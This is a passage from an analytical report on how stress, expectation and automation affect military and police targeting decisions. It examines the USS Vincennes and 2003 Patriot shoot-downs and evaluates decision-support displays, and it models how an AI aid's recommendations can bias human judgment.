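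*United Nations hostage simulation reveals how biased instructions skew eyewitness identifications* (Dolan, 2024) describes a newer field test with a less bleak result than Morgan's study. Mock insurgents held 122 people for 45 minutes. A week later, the captives identified the right insurgent in 38 percent of the line-ups that included one, which is poor given that each line-up had only three photographs. But confident answers were more often correct, unlike in Morgan's study. The test had no low-stress group, so nobody can tell how much of the error came from stress and how much from the week's delay.

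*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) covered 27 studies and found that stress had an overall effect of −0.31 on both identification and recall, which is fairly small by the usual conventions. The effect was notably larger when researchers staged a crime than when they induced stress in other ways, which suggests that mild laboratory stress understates the harm. However, not everyone accepts that stress during an event reliably harms memory. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* attributes part of the disagreement to method, because eyewitness researchers study complex events while many memory researchers use simple material such as word lists. *Correcting myths about stress and memory*, a 2023 commentary, finds that the evidence allows no strong conclusion either way. It also says that experts widely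 reject the popular belief that stress affects police officers less than other people.

The direction of these effects is more likely to hold in combat than their size, so the rise from 12 to 18 percent can't serve as an estimate for a battlefield. Real danger may cause larger errors than plastic pellets do, or different ones, such as freezing. But soldiers who have been under fire many times may be less afraid than a police officer facing the cannon for the first time.

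The memory studies give another reason to doubt interviews with experts, because officers may mistake details they learned from colleagues or an inquiry for their own memories. Someone who misremembers the cues can also draw the wrong lesson from the outcome.

### What stress does to recognition

Hou and colleagues cite research showing that paramedics shift from analytical to intuitive thinking in emergencies, and the paramedics they interviewed spoke of "falling to the level of training". This seems to support the idea that stress pushes experts towards recognition. The experiments on shooting and sleep loss offer only indirect evidence for it, because they didn't record whether people recognised a situation or compared options.

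That evidence suggests that stress leaves the quick match largely intact but impairs the steps that check it. Rehearsed responses survive fairly well, but imagining how an action would play out, or building a story to explain odd facts, requires holding several things in mind at once, which threat and sleep loss both make harder. A frightened expert may therefore rely on a simple match because the alternatives have become too hard.

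Fear and sleep loss can make people match a situation to the wrong familiar pattern. Fear makes "attacker" come to mind too easily, even for the officers with 15 years' service. Sleep loss makes it harder to notice a cue that doesn't fit. The captain who pulled his crew out of the burning house noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet, which he might have missed after three days awake.

The strongest evidence that experts perform well under threat comes from a 2016 Dutch comparison, which *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* also covers. Officers from a specialist arrest unit shot as accurately under threat as without it, at about 81 percent, while regular officers' accuracy under threat was 54 percent. But the specialists' anxiety barely rose, from 1.88 to 1.99, while the regular officers' rose from 3.07 to 4.65. The specialists may have stayed accurate because the threat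 hardly frightened them, so the comparison can't show how well they would shoot when afraid. It also measured aim, which is a different skill from deciding whom to shoot.

### Training under stress

*Stress-Activity Mapping* describes three phases of stress exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects them, then learn the skill, and finally practise it in realistic scenarios. They learn the skill before practising it under stress because people learn new things best when they are fairly calm.

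In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) tested the last phase with 27 police officers. Some practised against an opponent who fired coloured soap cartridges at them, and the others against one who didn't shoot back. Before training, both groups were less accurate when shot at. After training, those who had practised under fire no longer were, and the benefit remained four months later.

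Training did less for decisions. In the 2015 experiment, three weeks of practice, including practice under threat, did not reduce the wrongful shootings that threat caused. One possible reason is that realistic scenarios can reinforce the expectation of danger behind these errors if most opponents in them turn out to be dangerous. The students who shot a third of their friends similarly came to expect enemies because nearly everyone in the doorway was one.

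Perceptual training may work even though training people to withstand fear doesn't. In a 2021 experiment described in the same review, 43 trainees spent 20 minutes telling guns from harmless objects, with immediate feedback, while 44 others practised on letters. On a later test, the first group averaged 0.48 errors and the second 1.34, with no significant difference in decision speed. The first group had learned to look directly at the object instead of relying on peripheral vision. Nobody was shooting at them, so it is unknown whether the habit would hold under fire.

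The evidence on stress therefore suggests that an AI aid will help frightened or tired crews if it shows them the decisive information, but will cause more wrongful attacks if an early alarm leads them to expect an enemy. It also suggests that fatigue and overload will make people worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

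## Two mistaken shoot-downs: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988, the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, investigators could compare what people said they had seen with recorded data, which the interview studies lacked. The Vincennes crew misread correct computer data, while the Patriot crews acted on incorrect computer data.

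### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team rebuilt the incident from the ship's data tapes, which logged the aircraft's track and many of the operators' button presses. Most of the evidence about what people said to each other comes from their own testimony.

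The Vincennes had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats since 06:43 GMT. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared. Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late, at 06:47, on a routine trip to Dubai. Its transponder, part of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, was sending a code in Mode III, which all aircraft can use. Only military aircraft use Mode II.

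| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported | What Captain Will Rogers did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47–06:49 | First contact at 47 nautical miles, then a steady climb; Mode III only | "Unknown, assumed enemy"; some heard talk of a fighter | Was directing the gun battle |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet; still Mode III only | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s | Learned of a possible air threat at about the time one of his guns jammed |
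| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An F-14, though one officer called out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) | Raised a hand to acknowledge the officer; planned to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Some later recalled a descent starting here | Held fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Falling altitude | Was close to deciding to fire |
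| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet and 385 knots at launch | About 7,800 feet and 445 knots, descending | Believed that a hostile fighter was attacking; turned the firing key |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it, and it stayed inside its assigned airway throughout.

The F-14 identification came from a real signal, probably from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate IFF readout that covered one patch of sky at a time. When he selected the airliner, the readout was set to the area around Bandar Abbas, and it stayed there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. The inquiry concluded that he had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried signals unusually far. The ship's main system, which matched codes to tracks, never showed Mode II for the airliner. The tactical information coordinator,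 who kept the air picture up to date, challenged the airliner again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed on the big screen.

The altitude error is harder to explain because the coordinator's console showed the altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or might have swapped the two figures himself. Later events also distorted some of the testimony. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

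The ship's senior air-defence officer passed the reports that the aircraft was descending to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the inquiry, meaning people he had found reliable.

The ship tracked the aircraft for about seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire, and he knew of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. But the gunboats took most of his attention. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

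### Why the crew saw a diving fighter

Fogarty's report calls the coordinator's error "scenario fulfillment". Once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, the coordinator seems to have distorted the information "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The idea came from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who arrived after the hearings had closed. They said cautiously that the concept "could seem as applying".

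The police officers who shot more surrendering suspects when they expected return fire made a similar mistake, but they only glimpsed each suspect, while the coordinator could look repeatedly at a number on his screen. If scenario fulfillment is the right explanation, expectation distorted his judgment far more than it distorted the officers' judgment in those experiments. The term also describes the error better than it explains how someone could read a rising number as a falling one.

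Crist blamed fatigue, combat and tension for the coordinator's behaviour. The closest thing to a comparison group is the crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away. They heard the Vincennes report an F-14, but two of them judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight, and their captain decided it wasn't a threat. However, the Sides wasn't in the gun battle, and the airliner wasn't flying towards that ship, so stress, the aircraft's course, or both could explain the difference.

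Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, objected that studies of the incident had concentrated on stress, and looked instead at the organisation and its circumstances. The inquiry contains plenty of evidence for this view, including problems that even a calm crew would have had. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not finished qualifying for the post. The senior air-defence officer thought him weak and took the lead himself, but also had to report both battles to headquarters by radio. So many people used the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get a message through.

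Poor display design explains some of the errors better than others. The large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller console, remember it, and read it again. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and Navy researchers later studied this problem. Such a display might have helped Rogers, but the coordinator already had the correct altitude in front of him. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on equipment, tracing both this case and the Patriot losses to flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

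The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether they confused track numbers, as Navy teams later did in simulator tests. The airliner was briefly track 4474 before it became 4131. At 06:52, according to the inquiry's timeline, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner, but this aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not the reported 7,800, and the operator wasn't the coordinator. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but someone could still have entered an old number.

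Crowe defended the decision as reasonable. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It had left an airfield that the military used, was heading for the ship during a battle, and hadn't answered warnings. He doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

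Crowe's argument is too broad, because any of the ten civilian flights Iran had scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day could have met most of his conditions by flying towards the ship during the battle. The unanswered warnings were especially weak evidence. As the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* explains, the pilot was probably listening to air traffic controllers, and might not have realised that most of the warnings were meant for him even if he had heard them. Crowe was also not a neutral judge. He had given the first public account, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists its errors, including the claims that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor.

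A Navy history also called *The fog of war* mentions Rogers's reputation for handling his ship aggressively. That reputation may help explain why the Vincennes was in a gun battle, but it fits badly with his decision to hold fire at 20 miles. Rogers may have acted reasonably on what his crew told him, as the inquiry found, even though shooting was a disastrous mistake.

### One minute at a Patriot battery

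Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its main purpose in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as a missile. The computer identified missiles largely by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. A working IFF reply would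 have prevented the classification, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

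US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

The F/A-18 was lost in April, after commanders had tried to prevent a repeat. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a launch. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor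 searched for its target with its own seeker and, with no missile to find, hit the F/A-18. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The officer apparently took the track seriously enough to prepare for it, but by Hawley's account he didn't intend to shoot, so it is a stretch to say he decided to accept the computer's classification. An Army board recommended a reprimand because there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crew had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

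### Training, trust and rare targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

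With so few real targets, even a very low error rate makes a large share of alarms false. Two wrongful shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so by this rough measure the system avoided shooting down friendly aircraft in 99.995 percent of sorties. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that judged Patriot by its error rate per sortie would have trusted its alarms too much.

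The Board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and all nine engagements of enemy missiles succeeded or probably did. Human operators are too slow to manage the details of such an engagement, so the automation that endangered friendly aircraft was also necessary. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force had to approve every Patriot shot. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley argues that waiting for approval would often have taken too long to stop them.

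Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, blames the Army for trusting the system naively. After the 1991 Gulf War, it used less experienced crews and trained them less, largely through "rote drills". He had warned about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so in *Patriot Wars* he is partly describing how he was proved right. But the Defense Science Board had reached a similar conclusion about trust before *Patriot Wars* appeared.

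The Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less hopeful about this remedy, arguing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. He writes that a system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army has since taught crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to query its classifications, but as of 2017 similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

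A general rule to trust or distrust the computer would have prevented only one kind of error. Rogers's senior air-defence officer should have believed his console over his colleagues, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado should have doubted its console. The Patriot errors resemble automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, which researchers have tested in experiments, and the error aboard the Vincennes was nearly the reverse. Evidence independent of the first report, and someone willing to press it, would have helped in both cases. Aboard the Vincennes, the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" got only a raised hand in response. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in December 2024, the Navy listed a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, as quoted by Breaking Defense.

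### Recognise, critique and correct

In *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996) proposed the recognition/metacognition model, a way to check a fast judgment without replacing it with formal analysis. The officer first recognises the situation as usual, then critiques the reasoning behind that assessment and corrects any flaws. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes three kinds of flaw. The table shows how they apply to the Vincennes.

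| Flaw | What it means | Vincennes example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The evidence doesn't address the key question | An F-14 code says nothing about whether the pilot means to attack | Look for evidence of intent |
| Conflict | Some evidence supports the conclusion and some opposes it | Colleagues report a descent while the console shows a climb | Find out which source is wrong |
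| Unreliability | The evidence depends on an unexamined assumption | Silence suggests hostility only if the pilot heard the warnings and knew they were for him | Assume he didn't, and see what evidence is left |

Cohen and his colleagues want the officer to keep one concrete account of what is happening, list its weak points, and replace it if they become too serious. This differs from calculating a 70 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile. They argue that officers can't plan around an average of two incompatible situations.

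A critique could go on forever, so the model includes a "quick test" of whether to start or continue one. The officer should stop to think only if a delay is acceptable, the situation is uncertain or unfamiliar, and a mistake would have serious consequences. Otherwise the officer should act on the best current assessment.

By this test, someone on the Vincennes should have checked the altitude, because the identification was uncertain, an error could kill hundreds, and reading the console would have taken only a few seconds. The airliner came only about half a nautical mile closer every five seconds. There was also time for a longer critique at 06:51, when the aircraft was still 29 miles away. According to the inquiry, Iran's Maverick missiles had a maximum range of 13 miles, so even if the aircraft was carrying them, it would have needed more than two minutes to get close enough to fire.

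The quick test has a weakness because the officer judges the risk of delay using the same assessment that may be wrong. Someone who believes that an anti-radiation missile is seconds away will conclude that there is no time to ask whether it is a missile. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have met the other two conditions and still failed this one. Critique also requires independent evidence, and a battery without the wider air picture had little of it. A commander could partly solve the first problem by deciding in advance how long a crew can safely wait for each type of threat.

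The model draws on nine of the incidents that Kaempf and colleagues collected from naval officers, who had reported choosing almost all their actions by recognition. Cohen's group found that officers also checked and revised their assessments. The group based much of the training on differences between more and less experienced officers. Other evidence also suggests expertise involves more than quick recognition. Serfaty found in 1993 that experienced Army planners worked no faster than less experienced ones, saw the situation as more complex, and felt they needed more time.

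The training combined short explanations and demonstrations with practice. Cohen and colleagues tested it on active-duty officers at two Navy training facilities, and measured how the officers reasoned, how accurately they assessed the situation, and whether they chose appropriate actions. They were right to measure these separately, because officers can learn to list more doubts without judging any better. But success at a training facility would not show that a frightened officer in a gun battle will remember to look for flaws, especially because threat and sleep loss impair the working memory this requires.

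The two cases suggest that an AI aid will prevent errors like the one aboard the Vincennes if it alerts decision makers when a colleague's report conflicts with the recorded data. If the aid's classification is wrong, a person's approval will be a weak safeguard unless that person has independent evidence, practice with false alarms, and enough time to use both.

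## Aids that make the situation easier to read

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) built a display that made the evidence about each aircraft easier to read. In simulated air defence, experienced officers with the display identified the important contacts earlier and took more defensive actions in time. This is roughly what the evidence-accumulation model predicts for an aid that improves the evidence. But the researchers didn't report how often officers mistook a harmless aircraft for an attacker, the error that had prompted the programme.

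The Navy also wanted to prevent the opposite error. The captain of the USS Stark had decided not to engage an approaching aircraft he thought was harmless, and the attack that followed killed members of his crew. An aid that only made officers slower to shoot would therefore not have been enough.

### What experienced teams got wrong

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a baseline experiment that measured how well six pairs of active-duty officers performed with existing equipment. Each pair consisted of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. They worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention and many others that didn't.

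The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The number of such errors ranged from nine to 22, with an average of 14. The officers took only about half of the actions their rules of engagement required. The scenarios were deliberately crowded and ambiguous, so these figures don't show how often crews make mistakes at sea.

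Most of the errors were omissions, in which an aircraft came close enough to fire at the ship and the team had done nothing about it. Officers forgot whether they had already warned a contact, or how it had responded. Some dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it was still within missile range. Teams wrongly engaged an aircraft only twice, both times by skipping a required step such as a warning.

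An earlier pilot study had found similar problems. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) lists 148 errors by ten teams. In 33 of these, the largest group, a team lost track of the overall situation. In another 21, the team didn't act on something a member had reported. During one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one, even when ordering action against the hostile aircraft.

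Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly blame many of these errors on the limits of memory and attention. For example, to tell that contact 7022, now at 10,000 feet, was diving, an officer had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, while also checking two or three other contacts. Altitude was only one of about twelve variables that helped identify a contact, and it was often ambiguous. Officers generally treated aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 as more threatening, but many aircraft fly in between.

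### Matching the display to the officer's reasoning

The designers wanted to spare officers this remembering and subtracting. AEGIS officers relied mostly on feature matching and sometimes on story building, so the designers made separate modules for each. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe six modules in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

| Module | What it showed | What it was for |
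|---|---|---|
| Track summary | One contact's current data, clearly labelled, and the system's threat assessment | Quick reading |
| Track history | The contact's past altitude and range, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Feature matching |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for how well each measurement fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Feature matching |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Story building |
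| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest useful time for each | Remembering what to do |
| Priority list and alerts | Contacts in order of urgency, with the next action due | Not overlooking a contact |

The track history would show contact 7022 as a falling line. The commander could also use it to check what others were doing. During the evaluation, one commanding officer heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the track history, and immediately saw why. A similar check might have helped Captain Rogers on the Vincennes, if he had thought to make it.

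The basis for assessment used software to do some of what Cohen's critical-thinking training asks officers to do themselves. For example, it might show an officer that judging a contact a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon. The officer could then send a friendly aircraft to check. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite an earlier study of Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

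### Why the designers avoided commands

The designers intended all six modules to be status displays. Human-factors researchers contrast these with command displays, which give an instruction without the reasons for it. According to Hutchins and colleagues, Andre and Wickens (1992) explained that people performed better with a status aid because a command makes the user reason backwards, from the response to the situation that would justify it. Hutchins and colleagues also cite Crocoll and Coury (1990) to support their view that users must be able to verify a recommended action when a mistake would be very serious. They expected that an officer told to "engage" would want to go through the reasons before obeying.

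The finished system did not fully follow this principle. The response manager listed the actions to take, and its designers acknowledged that it combined a command with the information behind it. The track summary also labelled each contact a threat or a non-threat. This label was not an instruction to shoot, but it was in effect a recommended answer to the hardest question the officer faced. The officer could open the basis for assessment to see what the label was based on.

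### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new system added, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. At set times, they asked the commanding officer and tactical action officer which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

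| Measure | Result with the new system |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through the scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late in the scenario | About the same |
| Defensive actions taken in time against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Threatening contacts warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |

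The new system mainly helped officers notice critical contacts sooner. By the end of a scenario, teams without it had caught up, probably because the threats had become obvious. Noticing a threat sooner still matters, because a ship has more ways to respond while an aircraft is far away.

The lack of a difference in warnings is harder to interpret. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would put off provocative actions such as warnings and radar illumination. When that didn't happen, several of the naval experts argued that these actions were a poor measure of performance, because a commander with a good picture might reasonably decide against them. They may be right, but almost any result could be explained away like this.

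The result is more useful for checking another explanation. Teams might have taken more defensive actions simply because the display made them readier to see threats, as fear did to the police officers who shot surrendering suspects. In that case, they would probably have warned and illuminated more contacts too. A count of defensive actions against harmless aircraft would be a stronger check, but Morrison and colleagues don't give one.

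According to the abstract, talk to clarify the situation also fell significantly, but the significant result in the body of the paper is for routine exchanges of sensor data. About a fifth of all messages were for clarification, and only some kinds of clarification became less common. Officers asked less about speed, altitude and electronic signals, which the new display showed. They asked just as often where a contact was on the map and whether it had responded to a warning, which the tested version didn't show. This pattern suggests that officers were getting information from the display, since merely trying harder with a new system wouldn't explain why the change matched the display's contents so closely.

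Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new system 66 percent of the time. The officers mostly used the upper half, which held the track summary, track history and response manager. They made less use of the basis for assessment module, which showed evidence against their current view, though they rated it as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time. The evaluation is therefore only a weak test of the prediction that experienced officers gain most from seeing such evidence.

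Officers also disliked the comparison to normal values, which was meant to support their usual feature matching, and the designers dropped it from the next version. Evidently, experts don't always want a display that matches the way they think.

Eight teams are a small sample, especially for so many comparisons. The researchers couldn't measure what each module contributed, and they tested an earlier prototype. The one their paper mainly describes had its own map. Teams used the new system alongside the old displays, so the gains may come partly from having another screen. Because wrongful engagements were so rare even in the baseline experiment, a test of this size could hardly have shown whether the display prevented them.

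The programme's last experiment was also poorly suited to measuring the effect of the display alone. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams on ordinary equipment with eight that had both the new display and several hours of training. Even if the groups differed greatly, it would be impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the display. Only five pilot teams used the display without the training.

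Johnston and colleagues also describe a problem in the Persian Gulf, where a possibly hostile aircraft may be close enough to fire while it is still in its own country's airspace and the rules of engagement don't yet allow a warning. Relatively inexperienced officers often mishandled this situation. A display can show when it is about to arise, but better evidence can't solve the problem, and the crew still has to decide in advance what to do.

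### Helping people look in the right place

Other aids leave the evidence about each contact unchanged but direct the user to the contacts that matter. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) describes an algorithm that rated the threat from every aircraft on a crowded naval screen and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The 27 experienced Navy users responded to threats 25 percent sooner with the dimming than with an ordinary display, and the gain was largest for threats towards the edge of the screen. The dimming hardly changed which aircraft they judged threatening.

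The drift-diffusion model can explain this result. Its decision time doesn't include the search for the right aircraft, so shortening the search saves time without lowering the decision threshold and shouldn't reduce accuracy. But a shorter search doesn't make a radar track any less ambiguous, so there is little reason to expect better judgments. The prediction that people will become both faster and more accurate applies to aids that improve the evidence, such as the track history.

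A more recent aid alerts users only when they have missed something. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students, most of them with military training, protect a convoy by directing three simulated drones and calling in air strikes. An eye tracker followed where they looked on the main map display. If a drone was lost or the convoy entered a threatened area, and the student didn't notice within three seconds, the screen showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

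Students scored higher with these cues, but only if they had first done the task without them. Those who began with the cues did about equally well in both sessions. Half of the score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35 percent on completion time, and the rest on reporting late air strikes.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone equally. Suppose the cues add five points to the score and a second attempt adds another five. Students who get the cues second improve by ten points. Students who get them first gain five points from the cues in the first session and five from practice in the second, so their two scores are the same. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task, as Jei and colleagues suggest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because that would require separate groups with and without cues.

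The cues also did not reliably speed up decisions after an interruption. The median time for the more complex decisions fell from 11 seconds to 7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were students with an average age of 22, so the results provide little evidence about experienced commanders.

Some aids mainly reduce effort. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some of them with software that cued them to switch tasks and let them divide the work flexibly. Their "cognitive efficiency", a measure that balances performance against workload, was higher with the software. A lighter workload helps a tired crew, but cognitive efficiency can rise even if decisions get no better.

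### When the display is wrong

In 1993, Hutchins and Kowalski planned for the TADMUS system to reduce clutter by showing only the contacts that might matter. By 1996, the designers had decided that the system should not filter data, after officers who tried early versions said they wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

Filtering is risky because its mistakes are hard to notice. If an algorithm wrongly dims an attacker's symbol, an officer can still find it, but probably later than on an ordinary screen. If the algorithm removes the symbol altogether, the officer may never respond. As an invented example, suppose that officers normally take 40 seconds to respond to a threat, 30 seconds when the algorithm leaves it bright, and 100 seconds when the algorithm wrongly dims it. Dimming would then save time on average as long as the algorithm missed fewer than one threat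 in seven. Even so, saving ten seconds on most threats may not make up for responding a minute late to one.

Users in the dimming experiment spot-checked the algorithm's ratings as a safeguard, which St John and colleagues considered appropriate. Spot-checking takes time and attention, so people are likely to do less of it when they are overloaded, which is also when they most need the filter. They also have to know that the software is making choices for them. In the gaze experiment, 88 percent of the students said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because conspicuous alerts can annoy people. But people who don't know the cues exist can't notice when one fails to appear, and those who have learned to rely on them may assume nothing is wrong when they see none.

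The same problem applies to AI-written summaries for commanders. A report omitted from a summary leaves no trace in the text, whereas a dimmed aircraft is still on the screen. A summary can also turn "possibly descending" into "descending", and the commander would have to open the original report to notice the change. Links to the sources would make checking possible, but a commander with less than a minute will seldom have time to follow them.

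A status display can also present wrong data clearly. A basis-for-assessment display would have shown the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado a flight path that matched a missile's and the lack of an IFF reply, both of which wrongly suggested a missile. The most useful entry would have been the assumption that a friendly aircraft's transponder was working, but the crew would still have had little independent evidence to check that assumption.

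## Aids that recommend an answer

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared recommendations with displays that only organised information. Their 18 participants decided which targets to engage in a simulated command-and-control task. Correct advice made people faster. But when a usually reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with organised information alone. When a less reliable aid was wrong, both kinds of help reduced accuracy.

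Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data. This advice is still sensible, but it doesn't specify how reliable an aid has to be. A small extension of the drift-diffusion model gives a rough estimate, which differs between experts and novices.

### A head start for one answer

When police officers expected return fire, the model represented their expectation by starting the evidence total nearer to the "shoot" threshold. An aid's recommendation can work the same way. If the aid recommends "hostile", the total starts nearer to the "hostile" threshold, so the user needs less evidence to agree than to disagree. The 2026 proposal *Cognitive Agency Surrender* applies this idea to AI advice but does not test it.

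Let z be the size of the head start, positive when the aid points to the right answer and negative when it points to the wrong one. Then

accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

In an illustrative case with evidence quality (v), threshold (a) and noise (s) all set to 1, an unaided person is right 88 percent of the time. A head start of 0.5, half the distance to the threshold, raises accuracy to 97 percent when the aid is right and lowers it to 64 percent when the aid is wrong.

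The aid leaves the person's overall accuracy unchanged if it is right about 73 percent of the time, because 73 percent of 97 plus 27 percent of 64 is about 88. At that rate, mean decision time falls by about 30 percent, from 0.76 to 0.53. The person makes as many mistakes as before, but about four-fifths of them now occur when the aid is also wrong, so the person is much worse at catching the aid's errors.

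The break-even rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−2vz/s²)), which rises with the quality of the person's own evidence. With a head start of 0.5, a novice whose evidence quality is 0.5 gains from any aid that is right more than 62 percent of the time. With the same head start, an expert whose evidence quality is 2 gains only if the aid is right more than 88 percent of the time. This is one reason to expect recommendations to help novices more than experts.

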